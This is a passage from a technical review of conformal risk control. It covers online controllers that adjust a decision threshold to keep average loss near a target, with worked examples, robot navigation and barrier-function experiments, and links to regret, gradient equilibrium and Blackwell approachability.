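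Averaging the two variables worked about as well in the reported tests. But averaging lets a very high value of one cancel a very low value of the other, so the guarantee requires an explicit rule that returns the full set whenever either variable gets too low.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* also handles several parameters at once, for a fixed collection of exchangeable cases. One of its applications corrects predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

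### A threshold that depends on the input

A second loss works when the designer knows in advance which part of the problem might be neglected, but often nobody knows this. In *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, Zecchin and Simeone (2024) calibrated a tumour-outlining model on a stream of 2,098 images from five public collections, with a target of 0.1 for the share of tumour pixels missed. With a single threshold, the average over the stream converged to the target, but on separate test images the share missed ranged from 0.08 for one collection to 0.32 for another. If the collections were hospitals, patients at one of them would have received much worse diagnoses than the overall figure suggested.

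*ReCIRC* (2026) addresses the same problem in the batch setting. It gives every input the same risk budget and works out the threshold each input needs to meet that budget.

Zecchin and Simeone's online method replaces the single control variable with a function of the input, λ_t(x) = b_t + f_t(x). The number b_t is common to all inputs, and f_t raises or lowers it locally. With the sign changed so that larger values are again more aggressive, the updates are

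b_{t+1} = b_t + η_t(ε − ℓ_t),

f_{t+1}(x) = (1 − ση_t) f_t(x) + η_t(ε − ℓ_t) k(x_t, x).

The kernel k(x_t, x) measures how similar x is to the input just seen, x_t. In the experiments it was κ exp(−‖x_t − x‖²/l), which equals κ for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. With a smaller l, it falls faster. The constant σ shrinks f_t slightly at each step, and the step size η_t is proportional to 1/√t.

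Suppose ε = 0.1, κ = 1, l = 1, the current step size is 0.1, and the prediction set for some image has a loss of 1. If we ignore the shrinkage, the update to b_t lowers λ by 0.09 for all inputs, and the update to f_t lowers it by another 0.09 for an identical image. The total drop is 0.123 for an image at distance 1 and 0.09 for a very different image. Repeated failures on images from one hospital therefore enlarge the sets mainly for images that resemble them.

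In the tumour test, the localized method evened out the share of pixels missed across the five collections and brought the overall share closer to 0.1. It marked larger areas on images from the hardest collection and left those on other images about the same. On electricity demand in New South Wales, it reduced the miss rate at weekends, which a single threshold had covered less well than weekdays. Zecchin and Simeone also simulated a wireless transmitter choosing which beams to try for a user at a given location. The localized method tried fewer beams than a single threshold and gave a more even signal across the area. Running two controllers, one for users near the transmitter and one for those further away, still left the signal uneven.

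For independent data, Zecchin and Simeone bound weighted averages of the loss when the threshold function is averaged over time. The weights might, for example, count images like those from one hospital more heavily. In the limit, the weighted loss is at most ε plus a gap, which is zero for equal weights and can grow as the weights concentrate on fewer inputs. Some gap is unavoidable because, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the target for every individual input unless its sets are uninformative.

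For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem for arbitrary data bounds the distance between the average loss and ε by C/√T + κ. Both C and κ grow with localization, and the bound goes to zero as T grows only when κ = 0, which corresponds to a single threshold. In the tumour and electricity tests, κ was 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound guaranteed nothing.

This second term seems to come from the proof rather than the method. The shrinkage keeps f_t(x) between −κ/σ and κ/σ for every x. If b_t falls more than κ/σ below the value at which sets become full, every input gets the full set, and b_t rises again. The same argument with empty sets limits how high b_t can go. Since b_t follows the ordinary update, keeping it in a fixed range forces the average loss to the target, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. Localization still slows convergence, because it widens the range by 2κ/σ. With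 κ = 1 and σ = 0.0001, as in the experiments, this adds 20,000, and the bound would take hundreds of millions of steps to fall below 1. Convergence was much faster in the experiments, but the bound does not guarantee this.

The method has to store every past input, which is a practical drawback. In the tumour test, keeping only the latest 1,500 inputs made little difference, but keeping only the latest 500 gave results close to those of a single threshold.

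Localization doesn't always help when the data shift suddenly. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested Zecchin and Simeone's method with its default settings on several streams. On five synthetic streams, the method held its overall target, with coverage of 0.896 to 0.899. But after a shift, it violated the target by 0.018 to 0.036 more than the best trade-off available from another adaptive method. It matched that trade-off on two sets of language-model questions, and on a third source of text it did better in one run and worse in another.

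### Independent data and a bound at every moment

With independent data from one source, the batch rule limits the expected loss on the next case, but only on average over possible calibration sets. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, note that with 500 calibration cases and a target of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. Earlier methods reduce this chance to a chosen δ for one calibration size fixed in advance. But if the user keeps adding data and recalibrating, the true miss rate will almost surely exceed the target again and again.

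The method provides anytime-valid risk control, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new case, given the data collected so far, is at most ε at all sample sizes n simultaneously. At each n, the method picks the most aggressive λ whose average loss on the n cases so far is at most ε minus a safety margin γ_n.

To see why one margin can cover every candidate λ, let λ* be the most aggressive setting whose true risk is at most ε. The rule can go wrong only by choosing a λ above λ*. Since the loss never falls as λ rises, this requires the observed average at λ* itself to be at most ε − γ_n. So γ_n only has to allow for chance fluctuations at one fixed setting, and statisticians already have bounds on such fluctuations that hold at all sample sizes together. (The full proof also deals with jumps in the risk.)

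For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, with losses between 0 and 1, the formula gives these limits on the average loss observed in calibration:

| Calibration cases | Limit under the ordinary batch rule | Limit under the anytime-valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 8.8% |

For the first 52 cases, the margin is larger than the target, so the method returns the full set. After that, the margin shrinks roughly like √(log log n / n). Hultberg and colleagues prove that, for miscoverage, no predetermined margin can shrink faster and still work. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the anytime-valid sets needed only slightly more calibration data to be as small as those of the weaker methods.

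An online controller with a fixed step size can't offer this guarantee even on independent data, because its chance of a miss at the next step keeps changing, but it does adjust when the data change. The anytime-valid rule treats all its calibration cases as draws from one source, so its guarantee no longer applies after an unnoticed change. Hultberg and colleagues extend the rule to data that differ from the calibration cases in a known way, weighting each past case by how much more or less likely it is under the new conditions. The user has to know those weights, and Hultberg and colleagues leave open what happens when the weights are wrong.

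## How have conformal controllers performed in robots and other control loops?

In published tests, conformal controllers have usually kept their average loss at or near the target. Most of these tests were simulations, and the loss often did not measure what a user would worry about most, such as collisions. The main hardware test used a four-legged robot and measured how accurately it followed short paths.

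### A robot in a recorded crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues placed a virtual robot in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset and gave it a goal on the far side of a busy square. At each time step, the robot forecast where people would walk and planned a smooth path that minimized

Σ (distance to the goal − w_t × distance to the nearest predicted person),

where the sum runs over the points of the planned path. The path also had to avoid fixed obstacles and respect the robot's limited turning ability. With w_t = 0, the robot considers only the goal. With w_t = 1, a metre of extra distance from people is worth as much as a metre of progress. A larger weight is more cautious, so in the notation used here the control variable is λ_t = −w_t.

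The loss is the negative of d_t, the actual distance to the nearest person, and the target is −2 metres. The usual update then becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t + η(2 − d_t).

The weight rises by 0.5η when the nearest person is 1.5 metres away and falls by 3η when the nearest person is 5 metres away.

Lekeufack and colleagues compared this controller with three other planners. One used adaptive conformal inference to build prediction sets with a 99% coverage target and planned paths around them. The other two kept the weight fixed, one at 0 and the other at 1.

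| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Closest approach (m) | Average distance (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0 | – | 8.6 | 0.16 | 4.06 | yes |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 | 0.08 | 5.20 | yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 | 0.80 | 4.58 | yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.79 | 4.77 | yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | 0.61 | 3.30 | yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | 1.14 | 3.79 | no |
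| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | 1.12 | 3.99 | no |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | 1.27 | 3.60 | no |
| Fixed weight 1 | – | never arrived | 2.27 | 6.29 | no |

With step sizes of 100 and above, the conformal controller got the robot across in 16.2 to 17.4 seconds without a collision. At 50, the weight rose too slowly when someone came near. The set-based planner was slower and collided in every run, for two reasons. Sometimes the sets grew too late for the robot to swerve. At other times they left it no path at all, so it stood still and people walked into it. (The people in the video could not see the robot, and real pedestrians might have stepped around it.)

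The quick rise in the weight as people approached seems to have prevented collisions in some runs, but the theorem does not cover that effect. The 2-metre target does not explain those runs, because it applies to the average distance and every planner in the table met it, including the one that ignored people entirely. In the conformal controller's collision-free runs, the robot came as close as 1.1 to 1.3 metres and spent 10% to 25% of the time within 2 metres of someone.

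The update formula also has a problem at these large average distances. If d_t averages 3.8 metres, the updates push the weight below zero over the run, and a negative weight rewards the robot for approaching people. A usable version has to keep the weight from going below zero. This limits the control variable only at its aggressive end, so the upper bound still holds.

All the runs used the same video, start and goal, and the table has one run per setting. The set-based planner was tested only with a 99% coverage target, and a lower target would have given smaller sets and perhaps a faster robot. The comparison shows how planning around prediction sets can fail, but not how often it does.

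### Using prediction sets to check a path

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, also in simulation. The tests covered three patterns of crowd movement with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians in a 10-metre square, with ten trials of each combination. A planner that treated adaptive prediction sets as hard constraints again tended to stall. With eight people walking toward the robot, it averaged 102 seconds and never reached the goal within the time limit.

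Their own planner averaged 39 seconds in the same setting. It still uses prediction sets, but it applies them after planning:

1. It updates a bound on the forecast error for each number of steps ahead.
2. It plans a path with a penalty for coming too close to people, given those bounds. Because this is a penalty and not a prohibition, large bounds cannot leave the planner without an answer.
3. It checks the finished path against the bounds.
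4. If the path fails, it checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding position, slowing down, or braking while turning.
5. If none of these passes, the robot brakes, and the planner records that it had no certified action unless the braking path itself passes.

In the main comparison, this planner reached the goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. In a separate test with eight people walking in mixed directions, it reached the goal in every trial but collided in 20% of them. The planner with hard constraints reached the goal in only 20% of trials but collided in 10%. Preventing the stalls therefore did not always reduce collisions, though with so few trials these differences could be due to chance.

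Guo and colleagues also prove a long-run bound on how often the robot comes closer to someone than the required clearance. The bound is the target miss rate, plus a margin that shrinks over time, plus the share of steps at which the robot had lost track of a pedestrian or had no certified action. Conformal decision theory assumes that a safe fallback exists, whereas here having no certified action at 30% of steps would raise the bound by 0.3. Their reported metrics don't include the share of steps with lost pedestrians or no certified action, so the experiments do not show how strong the bound was. The margin shrinks slowly, like 1/log T. With the tuning constant set to 1, it is still 0.17 after 10,000 steps.

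### A conveyor belt and a trading program

In the factory simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, λ is the belt's speed. At each step, the robot attempts a random number of grasps, 10√λ on average, and each grasp fails with probability 0.2λ. The loss is the share of grasps that fail, and the target is 5%. These formulas imply that a speed of 0.25 meets the target exactly and gives about 4.75 successful grasps per step. Full speed (λ = 1) would give 8, but 20% of grasps would fail.

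The controller isn't given the formulas and has to find the speed from the losses. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, its failure rate never exceeded 5%. It performed as well as an oracle that was given the right speed from the start. Two bandit algorithms, which learn by trying different speeds, exceeded the 5% target. One was designed to maximize successful grasps, and its objective didn't include the 5% limit. The other was designed to minimize failures but took too long to learn which speeds were safe.

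The failure rate at each speed never changed, so this was an easy test for a method whose guarantee holds for arbitrary data. It still shows that the controller can find a suitable setting without a model of the machine.

The trading simulation tested what happens when the predictions are bad. Each hour for five simulated years, the program could buy or short one stock without trading costs if its forecast interval excluded zero. The stock's average return was 8% a year and its volatility was 20%, close to the historical values for the S&P 500. In one version, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with the returns. In the other, the correlation was −0.05, so the forecasts tended slightly to point in the wrong direction.

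The user's limit was a loss of 25% a year, but the loss function adds up the losing hours and ignores the gains, so this does not limit how far the account can fall over a year. With 1,764 trading hours a year at this volatility, a program that traded every hour would accumulate losses of about 3.3 times the amount invested, before counting its gains. A 25% limit therefore allows trading in only about one hour in ten with the good forecasts, and one in fifteen with the bad ones.

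The controller's losses, averaged over 100 simulations, stayed at the limit with both good and bad forecasts. With the good forecasts, the only strategy that earned more was a greedy one that traded on every forecast and broke the limit. With the bad forecasts, at least one other strategy earned more than the controller, whose guarantee limits losses but cannot make bad forecasts profitable.

A version based on adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage stayed far below the loss limit and gave up much of the possible gain. A lower coverage level would have allowed more trades, but the user would have had to find the level that corresponds to a 25% loss. The conformal controller takes the loss limit directly.

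A limit on total losses still allows a few very bad hours to cause most of the damage. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* controls the average of the worst losses. Its applications include managing a portfolio and limiting toxic output from language models. In both, the decision-maker sets a single number between 0 and 1 in each round.

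In *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026) use a related rule to decide when a controller in a data centre should request a distant robot's current state rather than rely on a prediction. Their method limits how often the controller fails to request the state when doing so would have helped, while keeping the number of requests low. They tested it only in numerical simulations.

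### Barrier functions with an adjustable margin

A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's state and its surroundings that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For collision avoidance, h might depend on the distance to a pedestrian. The robot must choose actions that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, then h may fall by at most 2 units per second when h = 2, by 0.1 when h = 0.1, and not at all when h = 0. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore never leaves it. A safety filter enforces the condition by replacing the action that the task calls for with the closest action that satisfies it.

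With pedestrians, ḣ depends on how they move as well as on what the robot does. In the decentralized setting that Huriot and Sibai study, the robot receives no messages from other agents and has to predict their movements. The filter uses these predictions and adds the control variable to the condition:

predicted ḣ + α(predicted h) + λ ≥ 0.

A negative λ increases the required margin, and a positive λ reduces it. At the end of each interval, the robot observes how people actually moved and computes the gap between the left side of this condition and the value of ḣ + α(h) for those movements. A positive gap means the filter was too lenient. The loss is the largest gap over all people and moments in the interval, compressed to between −1/2 and 1/2, for example with arctan(gap)/π. The user can set a negative target to make the filter stricter, on average, than perfect predictions would require.

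The method's barrier condition protects the robot at every moment, but only if the true movements are known and the robot carries out the chosen action exactly. The conformal update allows for prediction errors, but it bounds only the average of the compressed gaps. Huriot and Sibai describe this as a bound on the average gap, which is not quite right. For example, gaps of 20, −1 and −1 compress to losses of about 0.48, −0.25 and −0.25, so the average loss is just below zero while the average gap is 6.

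Huriot and Sibai tested the method on two scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, again with a virtual robot. These are their results for the first scene:

| Setting | Time to goal (s) | Frames in collision | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target −0.4 | 19.2 | 0 | −0.395 |
| Target −0.2 | 19.2 | 0 | −0.187 |
| Target 0 | 19.2 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Target 0.2 | 18.6 | 0 | 0.201 |
| Target 0.4 | 14.6 | 18 | 0.401 |
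| λ fixed at 0, predicted movements | 13.9 | 14 | – |
| λ fixed at 0, true movements | 13.9 | 13 | – |

The average loss was within 0.014 of every target, but looser targets did not always lead to more collisions: the robot spent four frames in collision with a target of 0 and none with a target of 0.2. The loosest target did worse than not adapting. Even with perfect knowledge of people's movements, the robot spent 13 frames in collision because it could not exactly follow the velocities that the filter chose. The loss does not measure this tracking error, although the extra margin from a negative target appears to have compensated for it.

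In the second scene, taken from the same video Lekeufack and colleagues used, every run included collisions. With a target of −0.25, the adaptive filter spent two to six frames in collision, compared with 13 when λ stayed at 0. More frequent updates and larger step sizes generally helped.

Some later work aims for a guarantee at each step. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, argue that a bound on average constraint violation is too weak when people are nearby. They set the safety margin with a form of batch conformal risk control that reweights past data to allow for dependence between steps. If the robot starts an interval safely and its action satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − γ, it stays safe throughout the interval with at least that probability. They report fewer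 collisions than their baselines in simulations with human behaviour modelled from real pedestrian data. This stronger guarantee requires past data that are informative about the current situation, while the online controller needs no past data.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proposes abandoning conformal prediction for this task, because the controller's own actions change the data it receives. Its method records how far the barrier function falls below the model's prediction at each step. For each candidate margin, it tests the hypothesis that these shortfalls exceed the margin too often. The tests use e-values, statistics whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. The method can certify a margin as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without data collected in advance.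 But using the new margin changes the robot's behaviour and may raise the risk, so the method needs a bound on that increase, which makes it more conservative.

A robot that sees only camera images may also never learn how safe its last action was. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to score the safety of each proposed action. The task controller may act only if its proposed action scores above a threshold plus an allowance for recent overestimates. Otherwise, a learned backup policy takes over. After each step, the filter compares the network's earlier score with an updated one and adjusts the allowance.

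In the long run, the task controller's actions bring the learned score below the required level in no more than about the target share of steps. The guarantee is about the network's own scores, so if the network makes the same mistake before and after a step, the filter doesn't detect an error. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not certify that the backup policy is safe. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

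### Tests on physical robots

The results described so far all come from simulations, although some used recordings of real people. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a physical robot in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* and used the conformal decision theorem to support their guarantee. Their method widens or narrows a margin around a forecast according to recent errors. When the forecast plus this margin indicates too much danger, the robot switches to more cautious behaviour.

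Huang and colleagues first tested their method in a highway simulation with 50 other cars, where it switched between a policy trained to avoid collisions and one trained to drive fast as well. Both were trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. When the test allowed speeds of up to 50, the fast policy lasted an average of 13.3 seconds before a collision or the 40-second limit, and the switching policy lasted 34.9 seconds. Much of this gain came from driving more slowly, at 25 metres per second instead of 36. But when they varied the switching threshold, their method also drove faster than the alternatives at the same level of safety.

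Huang and colleagues also trained a single policy that received the size of the allowance as an input, hoping it would learn when to be careful. In the same test it lasted 20.1 seconds, no longer than a similar policy without that input. They suspect that large allowances were too rare in training for the policy to learn how to respond to them.

The physical robot was a four-legged Unitree Go1 with a tracking camera that estimates its position. Fast movement can make the camera lose track. A small neural network forecast two steps ahead whether this would happen, and the controller slowed the robot when the forecast plus the allowance reached 0.8. The robot walked a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon, three times each. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a much wider range of speed settings than the network was trained on. They compared the results with those of a version that used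 the forecast alone.

The conformal version generally followed the paths more accurately but took slightly longer, except on the hexagon with the wider speed range, where it was both faster and more accurate. Huang and colleagues had no independent measurement of the robot's position, so they used the distance between the start and end of each closed path as the error. Coverage was above the 80% target in the two hexagon runs for which they plotted it.

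The guarantee in this test applies only to the forecasts of camera faults. The method can fall back on a wide enough range to maintain coverage, but this does not show whether slowing down prevents faults or collisions.

One rule in the controller can also make the robot less cautious. Because the network gave many false alarms, Huang and colleagues added a rule that speeds the robot up when the forecast minus the allowance is below 0.2 and their sum is above 1.1. A forecast of 0.5 with an allowance of 0.9 meets both conditions. The robot would then speed up when its forecasts had recently been unreliable, which is when the method is supposed to slow it down.

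Guo and colleagues also ran their crowd planner on a four-legged robot that used a camera and a laser scanner to detect and track pedestrians. They present this as evidence that the planner works outside simulation but give no success or collision rates for the physical robot. They acknowledge that their calibration accounts for errors in forecasting people's movements but not for errors in detecting people or estimating the robot's position.

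## What makes the controlled decisions useful as well as within the target?

The long-run risk bound limits the loss over a run of decisions, but it does not require the decisions to be useful. Suppose a robot stands still on 95 of every 100 steps and drives at full speed without looking on the other 5. It loses nothing while standing still and at most 1 on each of the other steps, so it meets a 5% target even though it rarely moves and is dangerous when it does. Whether a conformal controller does better depends largely on how its designer chooses the loss, the order in which λ arranges the decisions, the fallback and the step size. Online learning theory offers some further tests of usefulness, but it also shows that no method can guarantee the best possible result on arbitrary data.

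### Rules that meet a target without looking at the data

Prediction sets have the same weakness. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that, for 90% coverage, returns the largest possible set on 90% of steps and the smallest on the rest. The rule ignores the data, yet its coverage error shrinks like 1/T, as a conformal controller's does. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a version of this rule as a baseline. This version spaces infinite and empty sets evenly, so coverage equals the target exactly at the end of every cycle, but the sets are "practically useless".

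An even simpler rule returns the full set every time and never misses. For this reason, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) aims to minimize the average set size as well as control the miss rate. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), researchers in conformal prediction usually prove coverage but only measure efficiency in experiments. Similarly, for decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues prove a bound on the loss but only measure the robot's travel time and the number of items grasped.

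### A yes/no loss or a graded one

Suppose a robot passes people at a distance of 1 − λ metres, so that it touches them once λ reaches 1, and the target is 5%. With a yes/no loss for contact, every step without contact raises λ by 0.05η, where η is the step size. So λ rises until the robot touches someone, drops by 0.95η and starts rising again. In the long run the robot touches someone on one step in 20, however small the step size is.

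A graded loss could measure the fraction of the 1-metre clearance that the robot gives up, so ℓ_t equals λ_t when λ_t is between 0 and 1. The loss then matches the target at λ = 0.05, where the robot passes at 95 centimetres and λ stops changing. The average loss is 5% in both cases, but with the graded loss the robot can meet the target without touching anyone.

The step size still matters. In this example each update multiplies the gap between λ_t and 0.05 by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth per step. With η above 2, it grows, and the robot swings between keeping too far away and coming too close. (In a real crowd the loss would also vary for other reasons, so λ would hover around a value instead of settling.)

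A designer can also control a measure other than the plain average, such as the average of the worst 5% of losses. This is 0.05 for the robot that always passes at 95 centimetres, but it can be as high as 1 for the robot that stands still and then charges. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* controls this kind of average by turning the task into a regret minimization problem.

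### The order of the decisions and the fallback

The controller can only move up and down a single line of decisions. If changing λ only switches the robot between stopping and full speed, the controller can only alternate between the two. A useful line has many decisions between the two extremes, with risk rising gradually along it. If a dangerous range of λ lies below a range that is both safer and bolder, the controller can also get stuck before it reaches the better range.

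The fallback affects usefulness as well as safety. Suppose that ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, and a loss has left λ at 0.095 below its safe value. If the fallback incurs no loss, λ returns to that value in 19 steps. If the fallback incurs an average loss of 0.04, it still satisfies the theorem's condition, but λ rises by only 0.001 per step and needs 95 steps.

If the fallback has a loss of 0.06 at each step, λ falls by 0.001 every time the robot uses it and never recovers. The robot then stays in its fallback permanently and exceeds its target, even if moving would be safer. This could happen to a robot that stops in a crowd where people keep walking into it. Designers need to check the fallback's average loss before deployment, and should look for a fallback whose average loss stays well below the target.

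### The step size

A large step size tightens the bound but can make the controller perform much worse. For example, a machine runs without fault at any setting λ up to 0.6, and its output equals λ. At any higher setting it fails, with no output and a loss of 1. The user knows only that the machine is safe when it is stopped, at λ = 0 or below. The target is 0.05, λ starts at 1, and K = 1, so the constant in the bound is 1/η + 1.

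| Step size η | Constant in the bound | Failures before λ first drops to 0.6 or less | Range of λ afterwards | Average output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 422 | 0.599 to 0.600 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 | 0.51 to 0.605 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | −8.5 to 1.0 | 0.025 |

With η = 10, the first failure lowers λ from 1 to −8.5. The machine then stands idle for 18 steps while λ rises by 0.5 per step. It runs productively once at λ = 0.5, fails at λ = 1, and the cycle repeats. With η = 0.1, the machine also fails on one step in 20, but it runs productively on the other 19. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.051 for η = 10 and 0.061 for η = 0.1, so a user who chose the step size by the bound would pick η = 10 and get about a twentieth of the output.

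A very small step size also has a drawback, because the controller fails 422 times in a row before it reaches a safe setting. In general, a full loss moves λ by almost the step size η, so η should be small compared with the range of useful settings but large enough to cross that range in an acceptable number of steps.

The drone experiment is a partial exception, since the conformal controller did well there with very large step sizes. With a step size of 1,000, the weight on avoiding people rises by 100 when someone is 1.9 metres away. A fixed weight of 1 was enough to keep the robot from its goal, so the robot was probably switching between extremes.

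### Maximizing predicted utility

One way to build usefulness into the decision is the rule from Lekeufack and colleagues that takes the action with the highest predicted utility among those whose predicted loss is at most λ_t. Raising λ_t only adds to the permitted actions, so predicted utility never falls as λ_t rises. The rule also uses whatever intermediate actions exist, which makes it less likely that the robot can only stop or charge. But moving the cutoff can't correct a model that ranks the actions' risks in the wrong order. In the following example, the model predicts utility perfectly but misjudges the risk of two routes:

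| Action | Predicted loss | True loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side path | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Through the crowd | 0.10 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Around the fountain | 0.30 | 0.04 | 8 |

With a target of 0.05, the best choice is to go around the fountain every time, which gives a utility of 8. But no value of λ selects that route, because the crowd route has a lower predicted loss and a higher utility. If λ starts between 0.02 and 0.10 and η = 0.1, the controller takes the side path until λ reaches 0.10, goes through the crowd once, then returns to the side path. It goes through the crowd on about one step in 19. The average loss meets the target of 0.05, and the average utility is about 3.3.

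Lekeufack and colleagues state that the proposal has no guarantee on utility and leave this to future work. In the batch setting, however, *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), a paper on balancing competing objectives in language models, proves that conformal risk control with n independent calibration cases achieves expected utility within order 1/n of the best threshold's. The proof assumes that risk and utility both rise continuously as the threshold becomes more aggressive. The best threshold is then the most aggressive one that meets the target, and with enough data the batch rule chooses a threshold close to it.

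Planners that use prediction sets also need a rule for choosing an action, since coverage alone doesn't determine one. Wang and Dobriban (2026) derive a rule for the batch setting in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. For each action, they take the worst loss inside the set and, if the worst loss outside it is higher, add α times the difference. The result is the highest expected loss under any distribution for which the set has coverage of at least 1 − α.

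For example, suppose a 95% prediction set contains only the outcome that a pedestrian stays on the pavement. If a car keeps its speed, the worst loss is 1 if she stays and 100 if she steps out. If it slows down, the worst losses are 3 and 10. A rule based only on the set would keep the speed, because 1 is less than 3. Wang and Dobriban's rule gives 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 for keeping the speed and 3 + 0.05 × 7 = 3.35 for slowing down, so the car slows down. Their proof that the rule is optimal requires coverage for every input, which is generally impossible to guarantee. In practice they apply the rule to sets whose coverage holds only on average, and they report fewer critical mistakes in tests that included medical diagnosis.

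### Regret and coverage

A method has no regret if its long-run average loss is no higher than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The standard loss for prediction sets is the pinball loss, which for 90% coverage is 0.9 when the margin is one degree too narrow and 0.1 when it is one degree too wide.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* proposes regret as a way to exclude rules that ignore the data. Suppose a temperature model is always wrong by exactly 5 degrees and the largest allowed margin is 10. A fixed margin of 5 has zero pinball loss. The rule that uses a margin of 10 on 90% of steps and 0 on the rest has a loss of 0.5 on the wide steps and 4.5 on the narrow ones, which averages to 0.9 per step. Its total regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a no-regret requirement excludes it.

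*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows with a short example that low regret does not guarantee coverage. The smallest threshold that covers the true outcome alternates between 0.5 and 1, while the learner's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. For a coverage target of 50%, the pinball loss is half the distance between the two, so the learner's loss is 0.05 per step, compared with an average of 0.125 for the best fixed threshold. The learner therefore has negative regret, but its coverage is zero because its threshold is always too low.

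Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret implies coverage when the scores are independent draws from one suitably spread-out distribution and the learner sees no features before choosing a threshold. Under these conditions, the threshold can't be correlated with the outcome it is applied to. If the learner sees features first, the implication fails even for independent data, because the threshold and the outcome can both depend on the features.

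A stricter measure, swap regret, restores the link. It compares the learner with the best replacement for each threshold it used. In the example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 would remove the loss entirely, so the swap regret is 0.05 per step. If the scores at each threshold are spread out enough, having no swap regret is equivalent to having the right coverage at each threshold separately. (If all the scores were identical, any threshold would cover either all of them or none.)

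Requiring the target coverage at each threshold also rules out alternating between full and empty sets, since full sets always cover and empty sets never do. A decision controller can't fully meet the same standard, because its fallback is supposed to keep the loss below the target.

### Gradient equilibrium and Blackwell approachability

The slope of the pinball loss explains why correct coverage and low regret don't always occur together. For a coverage target q, the slope at the chosen threshold is 1 − q when the set covers the truth and −q when it misses. If the share of covered cases is c, the average slope is (1 − q)c − q(1 − c) = c − q, which is the coverage error. Long-run coverage is therefore correct when the average slope goes to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this condition gradient equilibrium and study it for losses in general.

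The condition means something different for each loss. With squared error, it means that forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average over the run. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to correct predictions of how long patients would stay in a Boston hospital system, so that the errors averaged zero within each ethnic group and marital status.

Low regret does not guarantee this balance. Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a forecaster is always exactly 5 degrees too high. Her mean squared error is 25, the same as that of the best constant forecast, so her regret is zero even though every forecast is too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for any data with some variation, forecasts can have zero regret and an average bias of at least one standard deviation.

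Gradient equilibrium does not guarantee low regret either. In one simulation, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran gradient descent on squared error with a step size of 0.2, using independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average bias went to zero, but the average regret did not. Each new draw moves the forecast, and one can calculate that at this step size the movement keeps the expected loss about 11% above that of the best constant forecast.

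Gradient equilibrium is also closely related to Blackwell approachability, a concept from game theory that dates from 1956. It concerns a repeated game in which each round produces a list of payoffs, such as a robot's loss and its energy use. The player wants the average payoffs to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does. If the set is closed and convex, this is possible exactly when the player has a suitable action for every flat boundary that touches the set's edge and has the whole set on one side. The action must keep the next payoff on the set's side of that boundary, against every move by the opponent.

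For a conformal controller, the payoff is the single number ℓ_t − ε, and the target set is all numbers at or below zero. The set's only boundary point is zero, so the condition requires an action whose loss is at most ε whatever happens, which is the fallback with K = 1.

Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) prove in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* that an algorithm for either problem can be used to solve the other, with the same error rate up to a constant. To turn gradient equilibrium into an approachability problem, they use the negative of the slope as the payoff and zero as the target. Earlier work had linked approachability to regret minimization and to calibration, which requires, for instance, that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. An algorithm for any of these problems can therefore help solve the others.

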